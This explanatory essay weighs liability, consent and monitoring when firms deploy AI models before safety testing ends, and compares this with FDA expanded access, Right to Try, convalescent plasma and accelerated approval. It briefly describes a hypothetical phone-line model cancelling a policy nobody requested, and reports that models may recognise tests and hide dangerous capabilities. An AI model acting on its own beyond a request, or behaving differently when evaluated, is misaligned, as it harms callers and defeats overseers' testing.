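# Who Bears the Risk When Customers Use AI Capabilities Before Safety Evaluation Finishes

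## What early access is and which duties must be divided

Early access to artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of a new AI capability by people outside the company that built it, before that company has finished safety testing or reported the results. Most of these people work for business customers, who want time to adapt their products to a new model. If the model causes harm in the meantime, it is often unclear who is responsible.

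Suppose an insurance company pays a supplier to run its telephone line. The supplier's software uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to talk to callers. The model's developer offers the supplier a preview of the next version, and the supplier connects it to the live line. The new version can look up a caller's records, change a policy and pass the call to a human. The developer is still testing it and does not yet know how often it takes actions that nobody asked for. A caller asks what it would cost to cancel a policy, the model cancels the policy, and two weeks later the caller's house floods.

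The case is made up, but firms do connect models to telephone lines in this way. OpenAI's profile of the customer-service company Parloa describes how Parloa's software prompts an OpenAI model during a live call to compose a reply, retrieve information or trigger other tools. *We got early access to GPT-5.1 Thinking. Naturally, we tested it* (Ostwald, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Parloa re-ran thousands of simulated calls from one insurance client's line, changing only the model. An instruction that had worked for months told the phone agent to answer every caller with a question. GPT-5.1 followed it too literally, asking callers whether they would like to be forwarded instead of simply forwarding them, so Parloa rewrote the instruction.

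That was a small fault, and Parloa found it by testing on simulated callers, which is a careful method. But the company also invited its own customers to ask for early access, so a new model can pass through two firms before it reaches the public. The practice continued in November 2026, when Parloa joined OpenAI's programme for testing unreleased models, according to EconoTimes' *Parloa Joins OpenAI's Early Model Testing Program as Deal Expands*. A private contract can determine whether a customer may offer a previewed model to the public. OpenAI referred customers with this question to their own agreements in *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, its help page for a June 2026 preview.

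### The parties and the documents

A safety evaluation is a set of tests, run by the developer or outsiders, to estimate what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards hold. The developer may publish the results in a system card, which some companies call a model card. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies have adopted these documents unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

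| Party | Who it is | In the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that builds the model and decides who may use it | The model's maker |
| Deployer | The customer organisation that puts the model to work in its own product or operations | The telephone supplier, and behind it the insurer |
| User | The person who operates the resulting product | Staff who set up and supervise the phone agent |
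| Third party | Someone whom the use can harm but who neither bought nor operates the system | The caller |

The caller is hard to classify. A caller who talks to the model is using it in the everyday sense, but did not choose the system, cannot change its settings and may not know that it is new. A spouse who shares the policy but never called is a third party under any definition.

### Four situations that look alike

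News reports and company announcements use "preview" and "limited release" for situations that differ a great deal in what anyone knows about the risk.

In the simplest case, customers get access before testing is finished. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) in this situation and announced that testing would continue during the preview and that an updated card would follow. This case raises the question of unevaluated risk directly, because a fault that nobody has looked for yet may cause harm.

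A developer may also have finished its tests without publishing the results. This matters a lot for responsibility, because the developer either knew of the fault or had results that could have revealed it, but it makes very little difference to consent. A deployer that has not seen the results cannot weigh them, or even tell whether the tests took place.

Sometimes an outside reviewer, such as a hired specialist, a research institute or a government, is still testing the model when customers get access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a US framework under which developers can volunteer their most advanced systems for up to 30 days of national-security vetting before public release. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it had named no partner and set no terms of access,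 according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). Early customers run little extra risk if the reviewer is only repeating tests that the developer has completed, but the evaluation is incomplete if the reviewer is still testing something the developer could not or did not test. The reviewer's independence also matters. Ziosi and colleagues pointed to research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

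A developer can also limit access to people it trusts because finished tests showed that the capability is dangerous. This mostly does not raise the question of unevaluated risk, because the risk is known and the worry is that the wrong people will get the model. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026, citing safety concerns. However, restricting access for safety reasons does not prove that every test is complete.

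One release can fit several of these descriptions. The GPT-5.6 preview went to about 20 partners, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. It was released before tests had finished, while outside testers were still working, and under limits the government had requested. A customer in that position needs to ask which tests are outstanding and who is running them.

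### Responsibility, consent and monitoring

Responsibility here means having to pay for harm. Under negligence, a party pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was careful, a rule that many legal systems apply to the makers of defective products. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. If none of these makes someone else pay, the person who suffered the loss bears it.

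Negligence is especially hard to apply during early access because a court will ask what a careful firm would have known, and much of that knowledge does not exist yet. The telephone supplier can say that it had no final results to read, and the model's maker can say that it warned that tests were still running. A court might accept both answers, leaving the caller with the flooded house with nothing. Strict liability avoids that outcome, but it holds a company responsible for faults it may have had no means of finding. An indemnity mostly settles which of the two companies bears the loss. The caller did not sign it, and its value is limited by what the company that gave it can pay.

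A common suggestion is that whoever controls a risk should be responsible for it. An anonymous expert argued this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, and concluded that the deployer should answer first for privacy and security, since it decides what the system records and who can see it. That seems right for leaked records, but the same rule makes the developer responsible for a fault that only the developer's tests could have uncovered. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) divides control more finely, into who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a given business action, and what evidence must be kept afterwards. In the insurance case, the developer decided to release the model, while the supplier and the insurer decided that it could cancel policies without a human check. Without a record of the call, nobody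 can show which of those decisions caused the harm.

Informed consent, the medical standard, is agreement given after a person has heard the known risks, the unknowns and the alternatives, with freedom to refuse or withdraw. A firm that signs a preview agreement can consent for itself but not for the people who call it. To be able to refuse, those callers also need an alternative, such as a human agent or the older model. One agreement can affect many people. Deutsche Telekom gained access to OpenAI's pre-release models as part of a deal to bring AI to 261 million customers, according to RCR Wireless' *OpenAI and Deutsche Telekom partner up for new AI push*. Not all of those customers will necessarily encounter an unreleased model.

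Monitoring covers who looks for harm, who reports it and who can stop the use. No single party can easily do all of this. The developer can see patterns across many customers and withdraw the model from all of them. The deployer can find out what happened to a particular caller and switch its own product back to the old version. Staff who supervise the phone agent may notice trouble before either company does, but they need somewhere to report it.

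Ziosi and colleagues described monitoring after release as largely voluntary and fragmented, with little shared information on where models run, how people use them or what harm follows. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. These figures cover AI in general, and early-access customers, whom developers pick by hand, may well do better.

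### Why medicine is the usual comparison

People who argue about AI policy often draw comparisons with medicine. When the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing of AI in July 2026, PYMNTS reported it under the headline *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), referring to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether a drug may go on sale.

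The habit makes sense because patients have taken drugs with unfinished trials for decades, under written rules about who must agree, who reports side effects and who reviews the plan. Officials have also counted at least some of the results. By comparison, AI has mostly voluntary incident databases.

Understanding the exceptions in medicine requires knowing the normal route, which NYU Langone's *Working Group on Compassionate Use & Preapproval Access Frequently Asked Questions* describes. After laboratory and animal studies, a company tests the drug in people. A phase I trial looks for intolerable side effects and a safe dose, usually in healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are often too toxic for them and are tested in patients from the start. Phase II uses a larger group of people who have the disease, and gives the first real information on whether the drug works. Phase III enrols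 even more people and often compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo. Many trials assign treatments at random, and neither patients nor researchers know who received which until the end, so that their hopes do not bias the results.

The FDA then reviews the data and decides whether the company may sell the drug. The whole process generally takes at least ten years, and the agency's review is a small part of it. Researchers sometimes run a phase IV trial after approval, because some side effects appear only once many people take the drug. The FDA's demand for proof of both safety and effectiveness goes back to thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in dozens of countries.

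Patients can get a drug earlier than this in two broad ways. They can use it outside a trial before it is approved, or the FDA can grant accelerated approval, which is based on early evidence, before a required trial has confirmed the benefit.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants repeatedly compared AI to drugs. It finds the analogy useful but warns that a drug has a stable chemical composition, whereas an AI system can change through updates, retraining or a new setting. A model's test results may therefore not apply to next month's version.

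### The case for early access and the case against

Delay can also harm people. A patient with no other treatment may die before a ten-year approval process ends. A model that finds security holes in software is most useful to defenders if they can patch the holes before attackers have a similar tool. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) makes a similar argument, objecting that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells those tools, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who makes it.

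Some faults appear only in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and so may not show dangerous capabilities during testing. If so, extra months of laboratory tests improve safety less than they seem to, and the developer could learn more from a small group of closely watched customers. Parloa's trouble with forwarded calls came from an old instruction in one client's setup, which OpenAI could hardly have had in its own tests. But Parloa found the problem without putting any real callers at risk, so the example supports letting customers test early much more than it supports letting them go live early.

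However, developers sometimes decide after testing that a model should not be released. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A customer that had already put such a model on a live telephone line would have exposed its callers to a model that its developer then judged unfit. This outcome is normal in medicine, where NYU Langone notes that the vast majority of drugs that enter trials never reach the market because they do not work or do more harm than good. The warning from Bengio and colleagues also counts against early access, since a model that behaves better under test gives even less assurance when the tests are half done.

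The developer and the deployer both profit from an early start, while the caller bears much of the risk. *The Watchtower Imperative* goes further and argues that companies with a commercial reason to release a model are structurally incapable of ensuring its safety by testing it themselves. The Astra decision suggests that this claim is too strong, but it was a single refusal, and the commercial incentive remains.

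Bengio and colleagues call the policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Early access is sometimes offered as a way out because it limits how many people are at risk while producing evidence, but it produces evidence only if someone monitors and reports what happens. If the telephone supplier keeps no record of the cancelled policy, or has no reason to tell the developer about it, the developer learns nothing from the risk the caller took.

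## Expanded access and Right to Try: unapproved drugs for individual patients

Unlike the caller in the insurance case, a patient who takes an unapproved drug must be told that it is unapproved and agree to take it. Most of these patients are clinical trial volunteers. In the United States, those who cannot join a trial have two routes. Expanded access, also called compassionate use, requires the FDA's permission. The Right to Try Act, which became law in 2018, lets a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer proceed without that permission. The manufacturer can refuse to provide the drug under either route.

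### How an expanded access request works

Suppose a woman has a cancer that no approved drug has stopped, and she is too ill to qualify for the only trial of a new drug. Her doctor first asks the manufacturer for the drug. Companies that test drugs for serious diseases must publish a policy on such requests by the time a phase II or phase III trial begins, with contact details and an expected reply time, according to FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026). The company may still refuse, and the FDA cannot overrule it.

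If the company agrees, it normally writes a letter that lets the FDA consult its confidential file on the drug. The doctor sends the letter to the agency with a form that takes about 45 minutes to complete. FDA reviewers then check the request against a federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.305, which sets three conditions for every kind of expanded access:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, and no comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment exists.
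- The potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease.
- Supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval.

For a single patient, the rules add two requirements. The doctor must judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease does, and the FDA must find that the patient cannot get the drug in a trial.

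According to the FDA guidance, doctors making that judgement often know little about the unapproved drug, and the agency usually cannot tell them more because the company's file is confidential. FDA reviewers may know more than the company itself, presumably because they also see its competitors' files. They therefore weigh the evidence on behalf of a doctor and patient who cannot see it. If new safety reports have come in, they can refuse a drug that they allowed another patient to take a month earlier. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a New York University working group on compassionate use, explained in *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), a FactCheck.org article, that the agency can use this confidential information to demand changes to a treatment plan before it agrees.

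Unless the FDA objects, treatment can begin 30 days after the agency receives the request, or sooner if it gives permission. Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2016 that the agency took a median of four days to process non-emergency requests. In an emergency, the doctor can request permission by phone, start treatment as soon as the FDA agrees, and send the paperwork within 15 working days.

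An ethics board must also approve the treatment. In the US this is an institutional review board, which protects people who take part in medical research. The full board once had to meet for every patient, but since 2017 the chair or another chosen member can approve a single patient's treatment alone. In an emergency, the doctor can treat the patient first and inform the board within five working days. For *Investigational Drugs* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked companies, doctors' groups and patient groups about the 2017 change. Of the 20 that knew about it, 18 said it was helpful.

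The patient then has to consent. The FDA's template form explains that the agency has not approved the drug, that the patient can refuse or stop without penalty, and that the drug may worsen the disease or have unknown side effects. It also warns that the FDA may order the doctor to stop treatment because of information the doctor isn't allowed to see. The patient can't weigh evidence that even their doctor hasn't read, so they are partly consenting to rely on the FDA's judgement.

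The form must also explain what happens if the drug injures the patient. One sample sentence in the template commits the hospital to providing medical care, and another says the patient or their insurer will be billed. The rules require the doctor to disclose the arrangement but do not require anyone to pay, and the US has no general no-fault compensation scheme for these injuries. However, federal consent rules forbid a form that makes the patient give up the right to sue for negligence.

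Once treatment starts, the doctor reports adverse events to the sponsor, the party legally responsible for that use of the drug. An adverse event is any medical problem that occurs during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. If a reaction is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug, the sponsor must report it to the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if it was fatal or life-threatening. When a single patient's treatment ends, the sponsor sends the FDA a written summary of the results.

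The doctor usually files the request and so becomes the sponsor, who must keep the records and file the safety reports for that patient, even though the manufacturer knows far more about the drug. This makes it easier for a company to agree, since it can supply the drug without running the treatment. But it leaves reporting to the doctor, who is least able to recognise when one patient's odd symptom matches another's.

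The conditions become stricter as the number of patients grows, so a doctor can treat one dying patient on evidence that would not justify treating a thousand. For a medium-sized group, the FDA requires enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and at least preliminary evidence that the drug works. For widespread use, the company must be running a controlled trial to support approval, or have completed its trials and be actively seeking approval. The full ethics board must review both kinds of group programme.

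### Abigail Alliance and the claim to a constitutional right

The FDA first issued expanded access rules in the late 1980s, at the height of the HIV/AIDS epidemic. *Going "social" to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* describes a turning point in 2001, when Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old with head and neck cancer, campaigned publicly for the experimental drug Erbitux. She died that June. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA in 2003.

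The Alliance claimed a constitutional right only for mentally competent, terminally ill adults who had no approved treatment left, and only to drugs that had passed a phase I trial. A federal judge dismissed the case. A three-judge appeals panel revived it 2–1 in 2006, but in August 2007 the full US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled 8–2 against the Alliance in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*.

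The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away life or liberty without due process of law. American courts have held that this protects some rights the Constitution does not list, if they are deeply rooted in the country's history. The Alliance argued that for most of that history Americans could take whatever medicine they liked, and that Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. It also relied on old legal principles that let people defend their own lives and penalise anyone who blocks a rescue.

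Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, answered that American governments had regulated dangerous drugs since long before 1962. The Alliance's historical evidence concerned proof that drugs work, but a drug that has only passed phase I has not been tested in enough patients to show that it is safe. He also rejected the self-defence argument, because nobody knew whether such a drug would save a patient's life or shorten it. Since no fundamental right was at stake, the government needed only a rational reason for its rule, and protecting patients from drugs of unknown safety was one.

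Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting with Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg, thought the majority had defined the right too narrowly. She saw it as a person's very old right to try to save their own life, and thought the government should need a strong reason to interfere with it. The two sides disagreed mostly about how to describe the right. The dissent's description is persuasive for a patient who will certainly die without treatment, but less so for the many patients who still have months to live, because a toxic drug can kill them sooner.

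The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008, so the ruling stands. The FDA had approved Erbitux for head and neck cancer in 2006, five years after Burroughs died. This supports the Alliance's complaint about delay, though few experimental drugs turn out as well as Erbitux.

The majority had also said that elected legislatures were better placed to strike the balance, and campaigners took the matter to them. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, promoted state "right to try" laws, and 40 states had passed one by May 2018, according to GAO. Supporters mainly argued that the FDA's procedure was too slow and burdensome for dying people.

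### What the Right to Try Act changed

In May 2018 the U.S. Congress passed the *Right to Try Act of 2017*, which removed the FDA and the ethics board from the decision to give a patient an unapproved drug. A patient qualifies if they have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two conditions, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so.

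To qualify under the Right to Try Act, a drug must have completed a phase I trial and not be approved for any use. The company must still be developing it, and must either have applied for approval or be running a trial meant to prove that it works. The drug does not qualify if the FDA has ordered its trials to stop, which is called a clinical hold. The Act therefore still depends on the FDA's supervision of trials, even though the agency no longer reviews individual patients' cases.

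The Right to Try Act requires the patient's written informed consent, but it exempts this treatment from the federal regulations that specify what a consent form must contain, and it does not list what the doctor must disclose. Depending on how careful they are, doctors could use the FDA's template or something much shorter.

Congress also limited what the FDA can do with the results. The agency may not use a patient's outcome to delay a drug's approval or count it against the drug, unless the company asks it to or a senior official finds in writing that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. The company only has to send the FDA an annual summary of the doses supplied, the patients treated, the uses and any known serious adverse events. Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule* reported that the FDA's proposed rule would not require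 companies to look actively for these events.

Under the Act's liability clause, "no liability in a cause of action shall lie against" a sponsor or manufacturer for any act or omission involving an eligible drug that an eligible patient received in compliance with the Act. The clause also protects anyone who prescribes or dispenses the drug, unless their conduct amounts to "reckless or willful misconduct, gross negligence, or an intentional tort" (a deliberate wrong such as battery) under state law. These exceptions do not apply to the manufacturer, so a company that follows the Act is protected even if it was grossly negligent. Nobody is liable for refusing to supply a drug.

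| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Serious or immediately life-threatening disease; no satisfactory alternative; no available trial | Life-threatening disease; approved treatments exhausted; patient unable to join a trial; drug past phase I and still in development |
| Who decides | Patient, doctor, manufacturer, FDA and ethics board | Patient, doctor and manufacturer |
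| Consent standard | Informed consent under federal rules on what the form must disclose | Written informed consent, with no federal list of contents |
| Reporting | Prompt reports of serious, unexpected reactions; a summary when treatment ends | Annual summary, including known serious adverse events |
| Liability | Ordinary law on negligence and defective products | None for the manufacturer; none for doctors short of reckless or willful misconduct, gross negligence or an intentional tort |

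If a doctor supplies the drug under Right to Try and makes an ordinary careless mistake with the dose, the patient or the family bears the loss. The Senate justified this in a statement attached to the Act, calling the treatment "an informed assumption of risk" by people who are already likely to die. People can reasonably accept such a risk, but the Act also removed the reviewers who had seen the confidential evidence, so the patient takes on more of the risk with less help in judging it.

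### How many patients have used each route

The FDA publishes the number of expanded access requests but not the number of patients. Its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* runs through fiscal year 2023, when doctors and companies filed 2,288 new single-patient applications for drugs and biological products and the agency allowed 2,261. Of the 27 it did not allow, 19 were non-emergency requests for biological products, which include vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. From fiscal year 2019 through 2023, the agency allowed 17,806 of 17,964 applications, or 99%.

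A rate that high could mean that the review is a formality. It could also mean that companies and doctors screen out bad requests beforehand, and that the FDA fixes problems by changing the treatment plan instead of refusing. The published counts don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include how often reviewers asked for a change. But they make it hard to argue that the FDA was keeping many patients from drugs that companies were willing to supply.

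The figures for Right to Try are much smaller. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. That is at most 21 drugs, since the same drug may appear in more than one period. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treated, as *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) specifies, but the agency does not publish the totals and did not answer FactCheck.org's request for them. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only "a handful of reported cases".

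*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* also cites a survey of 238 community cancer doctors, in which 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try. An attempt does not mean that a patient got the drug, so these answers are consistent with the small number of drugs in the FDA's table.

Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who supported the Act, now says it failed, but he credits it with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. The Act may well have helped publicize expanded access, but the FDA introduced the simplified application in 2016, two years before the federal Act, so any credit for that belongs to the earlier campaign in the states.

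According to the FDA's Right to Try table, the agency did not use Right to Try outcomes in reviewing any drug in more than six years, either to assess the drug's safety or because a company asked. Some patients may have benefited, but the agency learned almost nothing from their treatment.

### Why manufacturers refuse

Lurie told FactCheck.org that companies are "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far." In 2019, GAO looked at the websites of 29 manufacturers and found that 23 had a policy on requests. Of those, 19 would consider, though not necessarily grant, requests for individual patients, and 4 would not consider them. More than half of the manufacturers said they would require further steps, such as FDA review, even after approving a request.

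Some of the reasons are practical. The Congressional Research Service (2018) listed limited supplies, staff and facilities, along with liability and worries about how the FDA would use the results. A company still developing a drug may have made only enough for its own trials. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a charity that Congress set up to support the FDA, tells companies to consider whether they have enough supply and staff to offer the drug fairly.

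Trials also need patients, and fewer will volunteer for one that may give them a placebo if they can get the drug directly. The FDA guidance treats this as a serious problem for rare diseases, where even a series of single-patient requests could slow a trial down. It advises companies to start controlled trials first and to reserve expanded access for patients who cannot join them. Refusing one patient may therefore help later patients, who learn sooner whether the drug works, but the patient who was refused will probably not live to benefit.

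The most disputed reason is companies' fear that a death outside the trial will harm the drug's chances of approval. Patients who seek expanded access are often sicker than trial patients, so more of them will die whatever they take. Companies told GAO in 2017 that they feared an adverse event would lead the FDA to put a clinical hold on their drug.

*30 Percent of Drugs Used in Expanded Access Programs are Later Approved* (Mezher, 2017) reports that FDA officials looked at almost 11,000 expanded access requests over ten years and found two cases in which adverse events led to a hold on a company's drug development. Slides on the National Academies website give the figure as two of 1,033 commercial development programmes. One hold ended after some months, and the other was partial and covered only a specific group of patients. Development of both drugs continued.

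The FDA made 321 decisions on new drugs between 2010 and 2016, and 28% of those drugs had already reached patients through expanded access. It approved 84% of that group and 76% of the rest. Doctors are more likely to request drugs that already look promising, so the higher approval rate does not mean that expanded access helps a drug win approval. The FDA based none of its refusals on adverse events from expanded access, but in one case such events alone led to a potentially unfavourable statement on a drug's label about an interaction with another drug.

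FDA Law Blog's *GAO Provides Report Card on FDA's Expanded Access Program* argues that these numbers are beside the point, because a responsible company has to take even a rare hold into account. The FDA clarified its guidance in 2017 to reassure companies, and 7 of the 10 manufacturers that GAO interviewed called the change an improvement, but 4 of the 10 said the worry might never go away. A small company with one drug gains little from treating one more patient and could lose everything if its trials stopped, so it may understandably refuse even when the risk is about one in 500.

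The evidence on liability is thinner. Mezher reported that the FDA officials also searched legal databases for product liability suits by patients injured under expanded access and found none. Some claims may have been settled privately, and the family of a dying patient would struggle to prove the drug caused the harm. Still, the record doesn't suggest that lawsuits were a large cost to companies before 2018.

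Right to Try offers a rough test of these explanations. It removed the manufacturer's liability and sharply limited how the FDA can use bad outcomes, yet companies supplied no more than 21 drugs under it. If companies had held back mainly because they feared lawsuits and the FDA, many more should have come forward. Bateman-House argues that a company that wants FDA approval has no reason to avoid the agency when supplying an unapproved drug. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have both said they support FDA oversight of these treatments.

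Patients who get a drug this way often get one that never reaches the market. Mezher reported that doctors requested 408 different drugs between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, and that the FDA had approved 122 of them for at least one disease by September 2015. Drugs requested more often were more likely to be approved, so 3,365 of the 5,298 requests the agency allowed were for drugs it later approved, though not always for the patient's disease.

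### Convalescent plasma in 2020

Expanded access can also reach large numbers of people. In the spring of 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, and many turned to convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who had recovered, which contains antibodies against the virus. At first they applied to the FDA for one patient at a time. The FDA centre that handles blood products received 6,292 emergency single-patient applications in fiscal year 2020, up from 141 the year before, and plasma probably explains most of the increase.

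Handling patients one by one could not continue, so the FDA and the Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group, set up a national expanded access programme. Any US doctor could register a hospital patient on a central website. All the hospitals used the same consent form and relied on one ethics board at Mayo. Doctors sent reports on their patients to a single safety registry. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States Expanded Access Program* (Senefeld et al., 2021) reported that the programme enrolled 105,717 patients between April and August 2020. The programme had no control group of similar patients who did not receive plasma.

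This was a clearly better way to divide duties than thousands of separate requests. A doctor in a small hospital did not have to find an ethics board or write a consent form, and one team could see problems across the whole country.

The registry worked well for detecting some kinds of harm. Serious transfusion reactions usually appear within hours, doctors know what they look like, and they happen only to people who have had a transfusion, so researchers can count them without a control group. Senefeld and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of patients had serious adverse events, which was strong evidence that the transfusions themselves were reasonably safe.

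The registry could not show whether plasma saved lives. About 25% of the patients died within 30 days, but many people this ill with Covid-19 died anyway. The death rate would have been about 25% whether plasma had prevented one death in every hundred patients or caused one. Comparing the figure with other hospitals' death rates would not have helped much, because those hospitals treated different patients at different stages of illness, and other treatments were improving.

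The Mayo researchers tried to get around this by comparing patients within the programme, since some donors' plasma contained far more antibodies than others'. In an early analysis, 8.9% of patients who received high-antibody plasma died within a week, against 13.7% of those who received low-antibody plasma. The first rate is about 35% lower. When the FDA authorised emergency use of plasma in August 2020, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, told reporters that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick patients. The actual difference was about 5 in 100, and Hahn corrected his statement the next day.

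Even the correct figure only compared high-antibody plasma with low-antibody plasma. It might have meant that the high-antibody plasma helped, that the low-antibody plasma did harm, or that the two groups of patients differed in some other way. Joyner and colleagues later analyzed 3,082 patients more carefully in *Convalescent Plasma Antibody Levels and the Risk of Death from Covid-19* (2021). Within 30 days, 22.3% of the high-antibody group and 29.6% of the low-antibody group had died. This difference was a reasonable basis for running a trial, but a trial was still needed to show whether plasma worked.

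RECOVERY, a large British trial, provided the comparison by randomly assigning hospital patients to plasma with high antibody levels or to usual care. In results reported in 2021, 24% of patients in each group had died within 28 days (1,399 of 5,795 given plasma and 1,408 of 5,763 given usual care). The result is consistent with a small effect in either direction, but it rules out a benefit close to the size Hahn had described. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in critically ill patients, also found no overall benefit.

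Plasma did help some people who were not yet in hospital. *Early Outpatient Treatment for Covid-19 with Convalescent Plasma* (Sullivan et al., 2022) compared high-antibody plasma with ordinary plasma, given within nine days of patients' first symptoms. Of the patients given high-antibody plasma, 2.9% later needed hospital care, compared with 6.3% of those given ordinary plasma. The national programme could not have shown this because it enrolled only hospital patients.

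Results without a control group are more useful when the outcome almost never happens without treatment. FDA officials told GAO that the agency's 2018 approval of Lutathera, a drug for rare tumours of the pancreas and gut, was based partly on data from some of the roughly 1,200 patients who had received it through expanded access. These tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so the drug is the likely explanation when a treated patient's tumour shrinks. Survival in an epidemic is much harder to interpret because some patients survive without treatment.

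The plasma programme enrolled about nine times as many patients as RECOVERY's plasma comparison. If hospitals had assigned even one in nine of those patients by lottery, the US could have had a trial of the same size, probably months earlier. A fair defence of the programme is that many of the hospitals had no trial nearby and no staff to run one. Many families would also have refused a lottery once doctors were offering plasma to everyone who asked, and the FDA guidance warns that large expanded access programmes can draw patients away from trials. But in the first weeks, few people had recovered and could donate, so blood centres could not meet demand and some patients were going to miss out anyway. Choosing them by lottery would have been fair and would have provided the missing control group.

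## Accelerated approval and its late confirmatory trials

Under accelerated approval, the FDA approves the drug, so the company can sell it and any doctor can prescribe it in the ordinary way, without the patient registration, consent form and safety registry of the plasma programme. Evidence that the drug helps patients comes later, and sometimes it never comes.

### The exchange made in 1992

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, and Congress later wrote it into law, as FDA's *Project Confirm* explains. A company normally has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. For a serious disease with few good treatments, the FDA may instead accept a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of the outcome patients care about. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial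 to show that the benefit is real. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Some surrogates are well tested. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, give the example of LDL cholesterol, which the FDA accepts for ordinary approval because lowering it reliably lowers the risk of heart disease. Accelerated approval is for surrogates without that record, which need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Tumour size, for example, is a valid surrogate for survival only if shrinking the tumour with the drug makes patients live longer. A correlation between smaller tumours and longer survival doesn't establish this, since patients with smaller tumours may have had a milder disease to begin with.

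The early trials also provide less information about safety. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that, for 102 cancer approvals the FDA later confirmed, the main early trial had a median of 143 patients. A side effect that affects one patient in a hundred has about a one in four chance of not appearing at all in a trial of that size (0.99^143 ≈ 0.24). More than two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group, which makes it harder to tell a side effect from a symptom of the disease.

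In the programme's first decade, which began in 1992, 65% of approvals were for infectious diseases, mostly because of HIV. Between 2012 and 2021, 83% were for cancer, according to Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*.

### How tumours can shrink without patients living longer

In June 2020 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, for patients whose cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The evidence was a phase II study in which everyone received the drug and many patients' tumours shrank. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a survey by a software company, reports that one confirmatory trial then failed to show longer survival, and the drug stayed on sale. In June 2026 a second trial,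 LAGOON, also failed, whether patients took Zepzelca alone or with another drug. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Zepzelca remains approved as maintenance treatment alongside another drug.

The first study correctly found that tumours shrank, but a scan cannot show how long shrinkage will last. Cancer cells that survive the drug can grow back within months, and side effects can cancel out some of the gain. Older chemotherapy also shrinks tumours, so the study, like the plasma programme, needed a comparison group to show a benefit.

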